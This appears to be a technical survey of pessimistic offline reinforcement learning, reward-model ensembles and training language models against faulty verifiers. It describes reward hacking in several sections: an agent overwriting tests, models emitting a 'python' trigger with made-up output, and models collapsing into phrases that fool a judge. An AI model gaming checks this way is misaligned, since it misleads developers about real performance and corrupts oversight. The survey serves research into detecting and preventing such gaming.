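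The penalty Γ must be large enough that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, it exceeds the estimation error for every action in every situation. The method replaces any impossible result, such as a negative value when rewards can't be negative, with the nearest possible one. It then picks the action with the highest value and uses that value in the calculation for the step before. The estimated value of a plan that passes through three poorly documented situations is therefore reduced by three penalties.

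Systems that can keep experimenting often add a similar term as a bonus, so that they try uncertain options. If an option turns out worse than estimated, new data soon corrects the estimate and the system stops choosing it. An offline learner gets no further data to correct an overestimate, so Jin and colleagues subtract the term instead.

We can see the benefit of pessimism by splitting a learner's loss into three parts: how much the learner overrates its own choice, how much it underrates the best choice, and the estimated value of the best choice minus that of its own. The third part can't be positive if the learner picks the choice with the highest estimate.

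In the repair example, suppose that patching is really worth 0.70 and rewriting only 0.50. A learner that goes by averages picks rewriting and loses 0.20. The first part of that loss is 0.40, because the learner overrates rewriting by that much. The second is 0, because it rates patching correctly, and the third is 0.70 − 0.90, or −0.20. A learner that uses the lower bounds picks patching and loses nothing. It underrates patching by 0.04, so its first part is −0.04 and its second is +0.04, and the two cancel.

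Jin and colleagues call the first part *spurious correlation*, because the same lucky scores inflate the estimate and cause the choice. If the choice didn't depend on those scores, overestimates and underestimates would cancel on average. The second part, *intrinsic uncertainty*, comes from too little data about the best policy, and no method can remove it.

A valid penalty ensures that the first part is never positive, so the total loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties the best policy would encounter. If patching is the best repair, this limit is about 0.09, however uncertain the estimate for rewriting is. If rewriting is the best repair, the limit is 1.36, which guarantees nothing because scores only go up to 1. If rewriting is actually worth 0.90, the pessimistic learner loses 0.20 on every repair and gets no new data that could correct the mistake.

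Jin and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better than pessimism in the worst case, for problems in which rewards and the chances of reaching each next situation are linear functions of known features. Their guarantee for pessimism is weaker than the theoretical limit by a factor that grows with the number of features and the number of steps. A different method may still do better on an average problem, or on one that doesn't fit the linear description.

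### A sensor that is wrong a thousand times

These theorems hold however the people or programs that collected the data chose their actions, even if they were trying to mislead the learner. But the reward recorded after each action has to come from the environment's true reward function, and a tampered sensor breaks that condition.

Suppose the logs include a third method, in which the agent overwrites the tests and always scores 1. The table shows its lower bound after different numbers of trials, compared with 0.66 for honest patching.

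| Times the agent overwrote the tests | Average score | Lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.957 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.996 |

The pessimistic learner avoids this trick while it is rare and adopts it once it is common. The penalty measures how much the average might change with more data, so it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*. More data from a tampered sensor only confirm the false reading. Relying on pessimism alone protects an overseer against flukes and newly discovered cheats, but not against cheats that are already common.

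The developer could also subtract an amount that doesn't shrink, to allow for false readings. Subtracting 0.2 from both methods' scores leaves overwriting ahead of patching. To change that, the allowance would have to be at least 0.3 larger for overwriting, and the developer can't determine from the scores which method needs the larger allowance. The developer has to get that information from outside the record, for instance by rerunning a sample of the repairs on a clean machine with the original tests.

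### Pessimism about a learned reward

Developers often train language models on a reward that is only an estimate. People compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training pushes the language model towards responses with high predicted scores. Training searches through many possible responses, so it tends to find ones that the reward model overrates. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which limits the problem.

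They can also train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and take disagreement between them as a sign that the score is unreliable. There are three common ways to combine the scores: take the average, take the lowest, or take the average and subtract a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three are special cases or approximations of one formula:

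$$\tilde r=-\tau\,\ln\!\left(\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{-r_i/\tau}\right)$$

Here *r*₁ to *r*_K are the scores from the *K* models. We can picture an adversary who moves weight towards the models with the lowest scores and incurs a penalty, set by τ, for doing so. If the penalty is too large for the adversary to move any weight, the formula gives the average score, and if there is no penalty, it gives the lowest score.

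Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response 0.9 and the other two give it 0.1. The average is 0.74.

| Price τ | Exact formula | Average minus variance/(2τ) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very high | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.40 |
| Near 0 | 0.10 | no lower limit |

The variance rule matches the exact formula when the scores follow a bell curve, which these don't. At a τ of 0.05 it gives −0.40, although no model scored the response below 0.1. Small ensembles also measure variance poorly, with a typical error of about 71% for five models.

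The formula alone is no reason to be pessimistic, because reversing both minus signs gives an optimistic version, which values the same response at 0.78 when τ is 1. Hahami and colleagues derive the optimistic version from a Bayesian treatment that has no adversary. The reason to use the pessimistic version is that training exploits the reward model's mistakes, much as an adversary would.

All these rules rely on the spread of scores to indicate how wrong the average might be. Reward models often learn from data that record only which response won, so a slight preference looks the same as a strong one. Hahami and colleagues recommend training on graded confidence instead, to make the spread more meaningful.

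### When the reward models share a mistake

If every model in the ensemble overrates long answers, they all give a long, wrong answer a high score. The lowest score is then high too, and there is no variance to subtract. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse this case by dividing each judge's error into a part that all the judges share and a part of its own. With *J* judges,

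$$\text{error variance of the average}=V_{\text{shared}}+\frac{V_{\text{own}}}{J},\qquad \text{disagreement}=\frac{J-1}{J}\,V_{\text{own}}$$

The following panels each have four judges, and each judge on its own has an error variance of 1.

| Panel | Shared part | Own part | Error variance of the average | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent judges | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
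| Like-minded judges | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.08 |

The like-minded judges disagree a tenth as much, but the error variance of their average is nearly four times as large. A rule that subtracts for disagreement would penalise the better panel more.

Selecting the response with the highest score makes the error worse. Under Afrin and Shihab's assumptions about how errors are distributed, if a developer keeps the highest-scoring of 32 responses, the expected error in its score is at most about 1.3 for the independent judges and 2.5 for the like-minded ones.

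As with the household robot's broken sensor, the scores alone can't reveal a shared error. Finding one requires an outside measure of quality, which may also have errors.

In Afrin and Shihab's tests, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. At that level of correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the tests measured errors against another learned judge, whose random errors are indistinguishable from mistakes shared by the whole panel.

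They also compared ways of combining five judges' scores on 120 school mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each from a small model. Choosing the attempt with the highest average score gave a correct answer to 12 problems. Ranking attempts by their lowest score, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement, gave 13. At least one attempt was correct in 44 problems, so every rule picked a wrong answer in most of the problems where a correct one was available. The model was weak and the test small, but these results are no reason to prefer a pessimistic rule to a plain average. Using five judges did work better than using one.

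Training the members of an ensemble on different data can make them less alike. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, do this without a separate reward model. Their method, PEPO, builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model directly on pairs of better and worse responses. PEPO splits the pairs into separate sets and trains a version of the model on each. Roughly speaking, it then gives each response the lowest probability that any version assigns to it, and rescales these probabilities to add up to 1.

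Suppose three versions give response A probabilities of 50%, 5% and 45%, and response B 30%, 35% and 30%. On average, A is slightly more likely. Under PEPO, B is six times as likely as A, because all three versions give B at least 30%, while one gives A only 5%.

Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO needs good data only about the policy it is compared with, not about every possible policy. The proof covers a finite list of prompts and responses with a separate value for each, a far simpler setting than a language model. In practice, ordinary DPO improved for a few rounds of training and then got worse, while PEPO levelled off. PEPO's responses beat those of the starting model 76% of the time with Llama-3.1-8B and 87% with Mistral-7B, compared with 71% and 83% for the better of two rival methods.

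More caution did not always help. With two of the models, using more than two versions made the results worse because each version learned from less data. The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by a language model, so they would not reveal a mistake that the judge shared with all the versions.

### Learning without a penalty

A pessimistic agent that never tries an unfamiliar option can't discover that it is better. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two slot machines. The first pays out half the time, and the data contains only plays on it. A learner with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always plays the first machine. The paper's Bayesian agent considers many possible payout rates for the second. Once deployed, it tries the second machine a few times and then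 settles on whichever seems better.

Suppose the agent makes 100 plays and needs ten of them to judge the second machine. If that machine pays out 80% of the time, the Bayesian agent averages 0.80 per play, because it stays with the second machine after the test, and the pessimist averages 0.50. If it pays out 20% of the time, the Bayesian agent averages 0.47 and the pessimist 0.50. The Bayesian approach is clearly better here, but only because a bad play loses little and the agent sees the true payouts. An agent that tests an unfamiliar command on a live database may do damage it can't undo.

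Ni and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called NEUBAY and tested it on 33 datasets, mostly from simulated robots. It had the best average score on seven, and its lead was statistically significant on three of those. Across groups of datasets, it usually trailed the best conservative method, scoring 80.1 against 83.6 on one set of walking and running tasks, 64.7 against 73.3 on another, and 28.8 against 64.9 on mazes.

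NEUBAY's results depended heavily on the quality and variety of the data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets of poor behaviour, and on 5 of 7 with mediocre behaviour but reasonable variety. With mediocre behaviour and little variety, it was among the best on only 3 of 15. A learner can gain by departing from bad decisions in the data, but a narrow dataset gives it little information about what would happen if it did.

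The researchers also added an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY and varied its strength. These are its average scores on the walking and running tasks.

| Penalty | First benchmark (12 datasets) | Second benchmark (9 datasets) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 |

A strong penalty hurt on average, and a weak one made little difference on the first benchmark. But the effect varied widely between tasks. On one dataset of a hopping robot, adding a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. The comparison also favours having no penalty, because the researchers had tuned the algorithm's other settings without one. Like their competitors, they tuned these settings in the real simulator, which a developer with only a fixed dataset couldn't do.

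NEUBAY is somewhat cautious too. It learns partly from simulated runs, and it cuts a run short when its predictions become more uncertain than any it makes about the recorded data. It uses uncertainty to limit the length of these runs, without treating uncertain outcomes as bad ones.

### Uneven pessimism

The amount a learner subtracts from its value estimates may matter less than whether it subtracts the same amount from each. If two options have estimated values of 0.7 and 0.5, subtracting 10 from both leaves the first ahead, but subtracting 0.3 from only the first puts the second ahead.

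In *Generalization in offline RL*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) study this effect in learners that face situations they haven't seen before. In one example, a robot arm has to reach the centre of a circle. It trains with its shoulder at four points around the circle and must then work from any point. The task is the same from every direction, so good values should be too. They prove that if the pessimistic values respect this symmetry and the best action is far enough ahead of the others, the arm can perform perfectly from new positions no matter how pessimistic the values are. They also prove that mild pessimism can do arbitrarily worse if it breaks the symmetry.

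The proofs assume infinitely wide neural networks and perfect performance at the training positions. In experiments with ordinary networks, symmetrical pessimism still gave nearly perfect results at levels ten times the highest possible return. With asymmetrical pessimism, performance fell as the level rose.

In offline learning, the penalty depends on how much data covers each situation, and coverage is rarely even. If the logs contain more runs from one side of the circle, the other side looks worse only because it has less data. Weltevrede and colleagues suggest training the policy to act consistently across rotated versions of the same situation. An overseer who compares coding agents can make a similar mistake. If one agent has mostly worked in Python and another in Rust, a penalty for unfamiliar languages may reverse their ranking on a task where the language doesn't matter.

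Subtracting the same penalty from every estimate is harmless only when the overseer is ranking options. If the developer accepts any change with an estimated quality above 0.6, a penalty of 0.2 makes them reject some changes that would otherwise have passed.

### Does caution in training cause more cheating later?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) make a more serious criticism in *Pessimism's Paradox*, that conservative offline training leaves a model *more* likely to exploit a faulty reward later. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three levels of conservatism, with higher levels keeping the model closer to its starting point. They then trained each version further on mathematics problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward, and tracked how far this reward ran ahead of the model's real accuracy. Their measure of accumulated damage was 31.1 for the least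 conservative version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative.

The paper's explanation is that conservatism makes a model's responses less varied, so further training has fewer ways to improve them and exploits the reward models' blind spots instead. The paper's measurements barely support this. Entropy, a measure of how varied the model's word choices are, was between 0.81 and 0.82 for all three versions. During the later training, the most conservative version became slightly more varied. The paper also includes a short proof that conservatism reduces entropy, but the formula it relies on implies the opposite.

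The damage figures are doubtful too. There are only three, all from one model. Three numbers fall into a given order by chance one time in six, so the claimed significance level of 0.05 is impossible. The measure also divides each score by its starting value, and for the least conservative version the gap fell to minus three million, probably because the starting accuracy was zero. Because the measure ignores negative gaps, this could make that version look almost harmless.

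The experiment also penalised more conservative versions more strongly in later training for moving away from their starting points, so the extra damage might come from either phase. To test the claim, researchers would need to use the same later penalty for every version and repeat the training several times at each level of conservatism.

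## Training more on failures than on successes

A model that trains on a verifier's verdicts writes new answers at every step, so it can correct a mistaken estimate in a way an offline learner can't. But it can also find wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Some researchers therefore train mostly, or only, on the answers the verifier rejects. This protects against some false passes, but it has drawbacks, and there is little theoretical reason to do it when the verifier's errors are purely random.

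### How a false pass becomes a habit

The usual way to train a model on a group of answers to the same problem is *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO. It scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

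Suppose a coding model writes eight programs for one task. Two are correct and pass the tests, one is wrong but passes, and five fail. The average reward is 0.375, so each program that passes scores +1.29 and each one that fails scores −0.77. The wrong program gets the same boost as the two correct ones. If it had been the only one to pass, its score would have been +2.65. A lone false pass on a problem the model can't solve therefore gets an especially strong boost.

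*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses when false passes come to dominate the accepted answers. As their share of those answers grows, they contribute more to each update, which tends to increase their share further. The outcome also depends on how the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones affect false passes. If those changes favour false passes even more than correct answers, the share grows faster, and if they favour false passes less, it can shrink.

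In one of their experiments, a small language model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the last two digits right and the earlier ones wrong. The model started from a mixture of 30% correct examples, 30% false passes and 40% failures. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

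### Random errors mostly slow learning

Many verifiers with far more than a few errors still train good models. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, explain this for errors that strike at random. With *p* as the rate of false passes and *a* as the rate of false alarms, a good answer earns a reward of 1 − *a* on average and a bad one earns *p*. The difference is the strength of the training signal:

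$$J=1-p-a$$

If *b* is the probability that the model gives a bad answer, then in their simplified model of GRPO it changes at the rate

$$\frac{db}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

where η sets the size of the training steps and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* alone determines the direction. If it is positive, bad answers die out. If it is zero, the model drifts without improving, and if it is negative, bad answers take over. When Rad and colleagues flipped test results at random while training a model to write Python, accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of *J*, as predicted.

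The lenient test suite from the earlier sections has a *J* of 1 − 0.30 − 0.05, or 0.65. The strict suite has the same *J* because its two error rates are the same numbers swapped. A pass from the strict suite is much better evidence than a pass from the lenient one, but in this theory both suites move training in the same direction. Subtracting the group average already accounts for a verifier that accepts too readily, so random errors are no reason to weight rejections more heavily than acceptances.

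According to the theory, a noisy verifier delays success, sometimes for a long time, but doesn't prevent it. If the verifier never raises a false alarm, the remaining error eventually falls as the inverse square of training time, so doubling the time cuts the error to a quarter. With any false alarms, the same reduction requires four times the training time. The theory assumes that the model sometimes answers correctly, since training can't strengthen an answer that never appears.

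Experiments only partly fit this picture. Gupta and Joshi report that at a *J* of 0.3, Rad and colleagues' model scored 16.0 when most errors were false alarms and 14.6 when most were false passes, compared with 20.8 for a clean verifier. False passes did somewhat more harm, even though *J*, the theory's main quantity, was the same in both cases. The survey also includes a Llama model that collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although under the theory its *J* of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning.

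The effect of wrong verdicts also depends on which ones are wrong together. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on short programming problems and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of answers. With 20% of groups reversed, the average score late in training was within one percentage point of the clean result of 89%, and with 30% it was about two points lower. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, and at 20% the true loss could be nearly three points. Reversing a whole group flips the sign of every answer's score, so at a rate of 30% the average update still points the right way, with 40% of its normal strength. Reversing the results of individual answers instead, at a rate of only 10%, lowered the best score by about four points.

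They also replaced the tests with language-model judges that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 90% when training with the real tests, 87% with a 30-billion-parameter judge, and 70% with a 4-billion-parameter judge. They did only one run with each judge. The judges' errors probably weren't random, and a model can learn to exploit errors that follow a pattern.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

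In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested such patterns by adding faults to a perfect checker. Their models had to solve sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. In some runs, the checker made random mistakes. In others, it accepted any answer that contained a certain word, or any answer close enough to the correct one. The table shows how often each trained model was right on its first attempt.

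| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
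| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the two models were right about 21% and 16% of the time, so the "python" fault left them far less accurate than before. They learned to write Python code followed by a made-up "output" with an arbitrary number in it, rather than just inserting the word into normal answers. With "Certainly", they mostly opened with the word and then did the sum properly. Once every answer earned a reward, though, training no longer pushed them to get better at arithmetic.

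The researchers explain the difference by how good the answers containing a trigger tend to be. They calculate what each answer's group score would have been with a perfect checker, then average this over the answers that contain the trigger. A negative average means the trigger tends to appear in worse answers than usual. They trained OLMo3-7B with 51 different three-word phrases as triggers. Common phrases with a negative average led to collapse, while phrases with a positive average usually made the model stop improving early. Rare phrases with a negative average did little harm because the model stopped using them.

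Two of the phrases show how much frequency matters. "Reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same negative average, but the untrained model used the first in 12.8% of its answers and the second in 5.9%. When "reason step by" was the trigger, the model ended up repeating the instructions instead of answering, and its accuracy fell to 2%. Its accuracy reached 89% with "let me verify".

A verifier's error rate before training is therefore a poor predictor of how training will go. The "python" fault caused few false passes at first, so *J* was close to 1 and predicted almost normal learning. In another test, the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, either too high or too low. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the models did worse than with the full range, probably because the reward pushed them steadily to one side of the correct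 answer.

Whether a fault is dangerous also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so it never discovered the fault. The danger also depends on how consistent the fault is. When the checker accepted answers with "python" only half the time, the models did not exploit the fault.

False alarms did much less damage because a model can avoid them and still solve the problem. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo confused the language detector by repeating English words. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. A model has no such workaround if the verifier rejects every correct answer in some subject, because the model then gets no useful signal there.

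Similar collapses happen with verifiers that nobody has sabotaged. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that was easily fooled by phrases that sound like the start of an argument. By the end of training against this judge, 94% of the trained model's outputs had become "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

### A leaky test suite that did little harm

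Some natural false passes are much less dangerous. MBPP, a widely used set of short programming tasks, has about three tests per task, and a later extension adds about 105 more. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 of the tasks with one set of tests or the other, keeping everything else the same. Zhang had published the main analysis plan in advance.

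Reward during training was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests than with the extra tests. On new tasks, the model trained on the original tests was only 0.20 points behind the one trained with the extra tests. The 90% confidence interval ran from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 behind, well inside the 1.5-point limit that Zhang had set for calling the effect small.

Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. About 48% were wrong, so the original tests rewarded a lot of bad code. Most of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests, such as inputs that broke the task's rules. But the share of false passes didn't grow during training, and the wrong programs mostly resembled ones that the untrained model already wrote. On the task with the most persistent problem, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model had not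 settled on a single trick.

A likely explanation is that each of these false passes worked on only one task. A program that happens to pass three tests for one problem is no use on the next, whereas writing "python" earned a reward on every sum. Bad habits also had little chance to develop in this experiment. Training lasted 400 steps, the models were small, and even the extra tests improved results on new MBPP tasks by less than three points. A larger model trained for longer might find a trick that works across tasks.

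Zhang also found a way to locate the leaks before training that takes little compute. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang calculated the share of programs passing the original tests that failed the extra ones. This share closely predicted the tasks on which training would later reward false passes, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On tasks with a leak, 46% of the rewarded programs were false passes, compared with 2% on the others.

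### Learning from rejected answers

If a model can learn to produce false passes, one response is to stop rewarding accepted answers and train only on rejected ones. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, found that a model can learn something useful this way, even though a rejection shows only that one answer is wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with known answers, using only the accepted answers, only the rejected ones, or both. The table shows the share of test problems that the model solved in one attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts.

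| Training signal | One attempt | 256 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Accepted answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Rejected answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both, with GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% |
| Both, with accepted answers weighted at 0.1 | 76.6% | 96.7% |

Training on rejected answers works because the model already gives some probability to alternatives. Suppose that at one point in a solution, it gives "7" a probability of 50%, "6" 30% and "2" 20%. It writes "6", and the verifier rejects the final answer. Under Zhu and colleagues' formula, the update lowers the model's internal score for "6" by 0.21 units and raises the scores for "7" by 0.15 and "2" by 0.06. The alternatives gain in proportion to the probabilities the model already gave them.

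If the model had written "7" and the verifier had accepted the answer, the update would have raised the probability of "7" and lowered that of both alternatives, even if "2" would also have led to a correct solution. Many such updates make the model's answers less varied. It gets better at the approach it already uses most but loses others that would have solved harder problems. Training on rejections alone also stops changing the model once it no longer makes the mistake.

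This method works only if the model's second choices are good. If "2" and "7" were also wrong, suppressing "6" would only make other mistakes more likely. The experiment supports training on failures as a way to keep answers varied, but its verifier was reliable, so it doesn't show what happens when many of the accepted answers are wrong.

### Negative-Only Policy Optimization

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to one-sided checks. It treats a check as one-sided if close to 100% of the answers it rejects are wrong, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong is also well above zero. The share of all wrong answers that the check catches shows how much a model can learn from it.

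The researchers measured all three on answers from Qwen3-4B before training. The coding checks used only the few public tests that come with each problem. The logic check tested whether an answer had the right form and allowed values, without using the puzzle's clues. For mathematics, the same model searched its own solutions for definite errors.

| Problems | Check | Rejected answers that are wrong | Accepted answers that are wrong | Wrong answers that the check catches |
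| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeContests | Public tests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | Public tests | 100% | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| TACO (coding) | Public tests | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic | Form and allowed values | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | The model itself | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

The 100% figures are by design, because a correct answer must pass these checks. The public tests for TACO catch nearly as many mistakes as those for CodeContests, but the model rarely solves a TACO problem, so most answers that pass are still wrong.

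The mathematics check is the most lopsided. By these figures, a rejection multiplies by about 23 the odds that an answer is wrong, while an acceptance multiplies by only 1.1 the odds that it is right.

Negative-Only Policy Optimization, or NOPO, trains the model as follows:

1. The model writes 16 answers to a problem, and the check accepts or rejects each one.
2. The accepted answers get no reward, and the training program only counts them.
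3. For each rejected answer, the program compares its current probability π with its probability π₀ in the original model, and makes it less likely by reducing the loss

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\ln\!\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

4. It multiplies the loss for the whole group by the share of the 16 answers that the check accepted.

The loss in step 3 keeps the model from moving ever further away from an old mistake. The push against a rejected answer has a strength of 1 while the answer is as likely as it was originally, and weakens as the answer becomes less likely. With β set to 0.1, as in the paper, the strength falls to about a half when the answer is 22,000 times less likely than before. That is a smaller change than it sounds, because a long answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of thousands of words and symbols.

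Step 4 deals with problems on which all 16 of the model's answers fail. Pushing the model away from all of them may lead it to other bad answers. The table shows the total push at the start of training, with and without the weight.

| Accepted answers out of 16 | Total push without the weight | Total push with the weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 12 | 4 | 3 |
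| 16 | 0 | 0 |

The weight shifts the heaviest training from problems far beyond the model's ability to problems where about half of its answers pass. In tests on three sets of coding problems not used in training, the weight raised the average share solved within 16 attempts from 38.5% to 41.4%.

False passes still have some influence under this method. When training makes a rejected answer less likely, the lost probability goes to other answers, including wrong ones that the check would accept. False passes also count towards the weight in step 4. But the model never gets a direct reward for producing one, so a trick such as writing "python" would spread more slowly.

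### Better over many attempts, worse on the first

Across the five sets of problems, Qwen3-4B solved an average of 46.9% within 16 attempts before training, 48.9% after GRPO and 52.9% after NOPO. It reached 50.7% with the weighted method from Zhu and colleagues, which counts accepted answers a tenth as much as rejected ones. The order was the same for the larger Qwen3-8B.

The advantage depends on how many attempts the model gets. These are the results on CodeContests for Qwen3-4B.

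| Attempts | Before training | GRPO | Accepted answers weighted at 0.1 | NOPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25.0% | 37.2% | 22.4% | 26.9% |
| 4 | 33.5% | 40.7% | 37.0% | 40.6% |
| 16 | 41.2% | 43.8% | 47.6% | 50.5% |
| 512 | 51.1% | 48.5% | 63.6% | 67.0% |

GRPO is the better choice here for a developer who wants one good answer, even though it tends to reward false passes. NOPO barely improves first-attempt accuracy, and on LiveCodeBench it left accuracy slightly lower than before training. The weighted method also lowered first-attempt accuracy on CodeContests.

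NOPO's lead at 16 attempts is also harder to use than it looks. Xu and colleagues count a problem as solved if any attempt passes all the hidden tests, but a developer who has only the public tests has to choose among the programs that pass them. After NOPO training, 16.6% of the programs that passed the public tests were wrong.

The gain over GRPO nearly disappeared on the mathematics problems, where the check caught only 9% to 13% of wrong answers. The smaller model scored 0.9 points higher than with GRPO, and the larger one scored 0.5 points lower. The method learns only from rejections, so it had little to learn from when the check rejected so few answers.

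For the main results, the researchers trained and tested on the same problems, though training never used the hidden tests. The gains also carried over to new problems. After training on CodeContests, the NOPO model solved 40.6% of LiveCodeBench problems within 16 attempts, compared with 34.4% for the untrained model and 32.6% for GRPO. With long training, every method that relied mainly on rejections could make the model's answers increasingly random, so the researchers had to watch for this and go back to an earlier version.

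It is less clear that NOPO works because it relies less on unreliable acceptances. If false passes were the main problem, its lead over GRPO should be largest where the highest share of accepted answers is wrong. But the lead was 6.7 points on CodeContests, where 21% of accepted answers were wrong, and 5.0 points on ZebraLogic, where 73% were. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar benefit with a reliable verifier when the model had many attempts. Much of the gain may therefore come from keeping the model's answers varied. Training with NOPO on the full hidden tests would help separate the two explanations.

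### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows the verifier's error rates can keep using its acceptances and adjust the rewards instead. Gupta and Joshi describe two such corrections. A *backward* correction uses both rates to replace the reward *r* with a score that is right on average:

$$\frac{r-p}{1-p-a}$$

For the lenient suite, a pass becomes +1.08 and a failure becomes −0.46. On average, good work then scores 1 (0.95 × 1.08 − 0.05 × 0.46) and bad work scores 0. GRPO's rescaling would cancel this adjustment, so methods of this kind apply the adjustment after the rescaling.

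The correction becomes too noisy to be useful as *J* approaches zero. If the suite passed 60% of bad work and failed 30% of good work, *J* would be 0.1. A pass would then count as +4 and a failure as −6. The scores would still be right on average, but each random error would shift a score by 10 points.

A *forward* correction needs only the false-alarm rate, which the developer can estimate during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small second verifier. In one experiment where false alarms depended on the answer's format, this correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. The survey reports that, with real verifiers, these corrections produced gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points on a rule-based reward.

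Both corrections assume that every bad answer has the same chance of passing and every good answer the same chance of failing. When researchers used the model's own mistakes as the reference answers, the forward correction failed even though they gave it the true error rates. An average rate doesn't show which mistake the verifier rewards on a particular problem. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either correction on a false pass that a model can learn to trigger. Either would probably fail there, because the error rates change too quickly. Egashira and colleagues used a checker that accepted near misses, and its false-pass rate rose to almost 100% within about the first 50 of 500 training steps.

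| Method | What it needs | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | Mostly random errors, with *J* above zero | The model finds a false pass that it can repeat |
| Accepted answers weighted at 0.1 | Reliable rejections | It still rewards false passes, though less, and can make first attempts worse |
| NOPO | Reliable rejections, and some accepted answers to most problems | The check catches few mistakes, or the model gets only one attempt |
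| Backward correction | Both error rates | *J* is close to zero, or the rates change |
| Forward correction | The false-alarm rate | Errors follow the model's own mistakes |

### Auditing some of the accepted answers

All these methods face a limit that Moya and colleagues prove for verifiers without false alarms. As with the household robot, even a complete record of answers, verdicts and updates fits two opposite worlds equally well, here with the correct answers and false passes swapped. So no method that uses only the verifier's verdicts, including training only on rejections, can guarantee fewer false passes without risking the loss of correct answers.

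The developer therefore needs some information from outside the verifier. Moya and colleagues have someone audit a share of the accepted answers and label each as correct or wrong. Training then makes the false passes found in the audit less likely, using only adjustments that, for a small enough step, don't change how much the acceptance rate rises. Any probability that false passes lose must then go to correct answers.

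In the digit-replacement task, ordinary training left 2.2% of answers correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised this to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. The task suits audits because its false passes all exploit the same gap, so a small sample shows what they look like. But an audit can't steer the model away from a kind of mistake that never appears in the sample.

Egashira and colleagues tried using a perfect checker for some of the training steps. Using it on one step in ten rescued most of the models that had stopped improving early. With the "python" fault, training still collapsed at that rate, and only using the perfect checker on every second step prevented it. Even then, the models usually kept using the trigger, but alongside correct reasoning. The faulty checker still accepted nearly everything, so almost all of the useful training came from the steps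 with the perfect checker.

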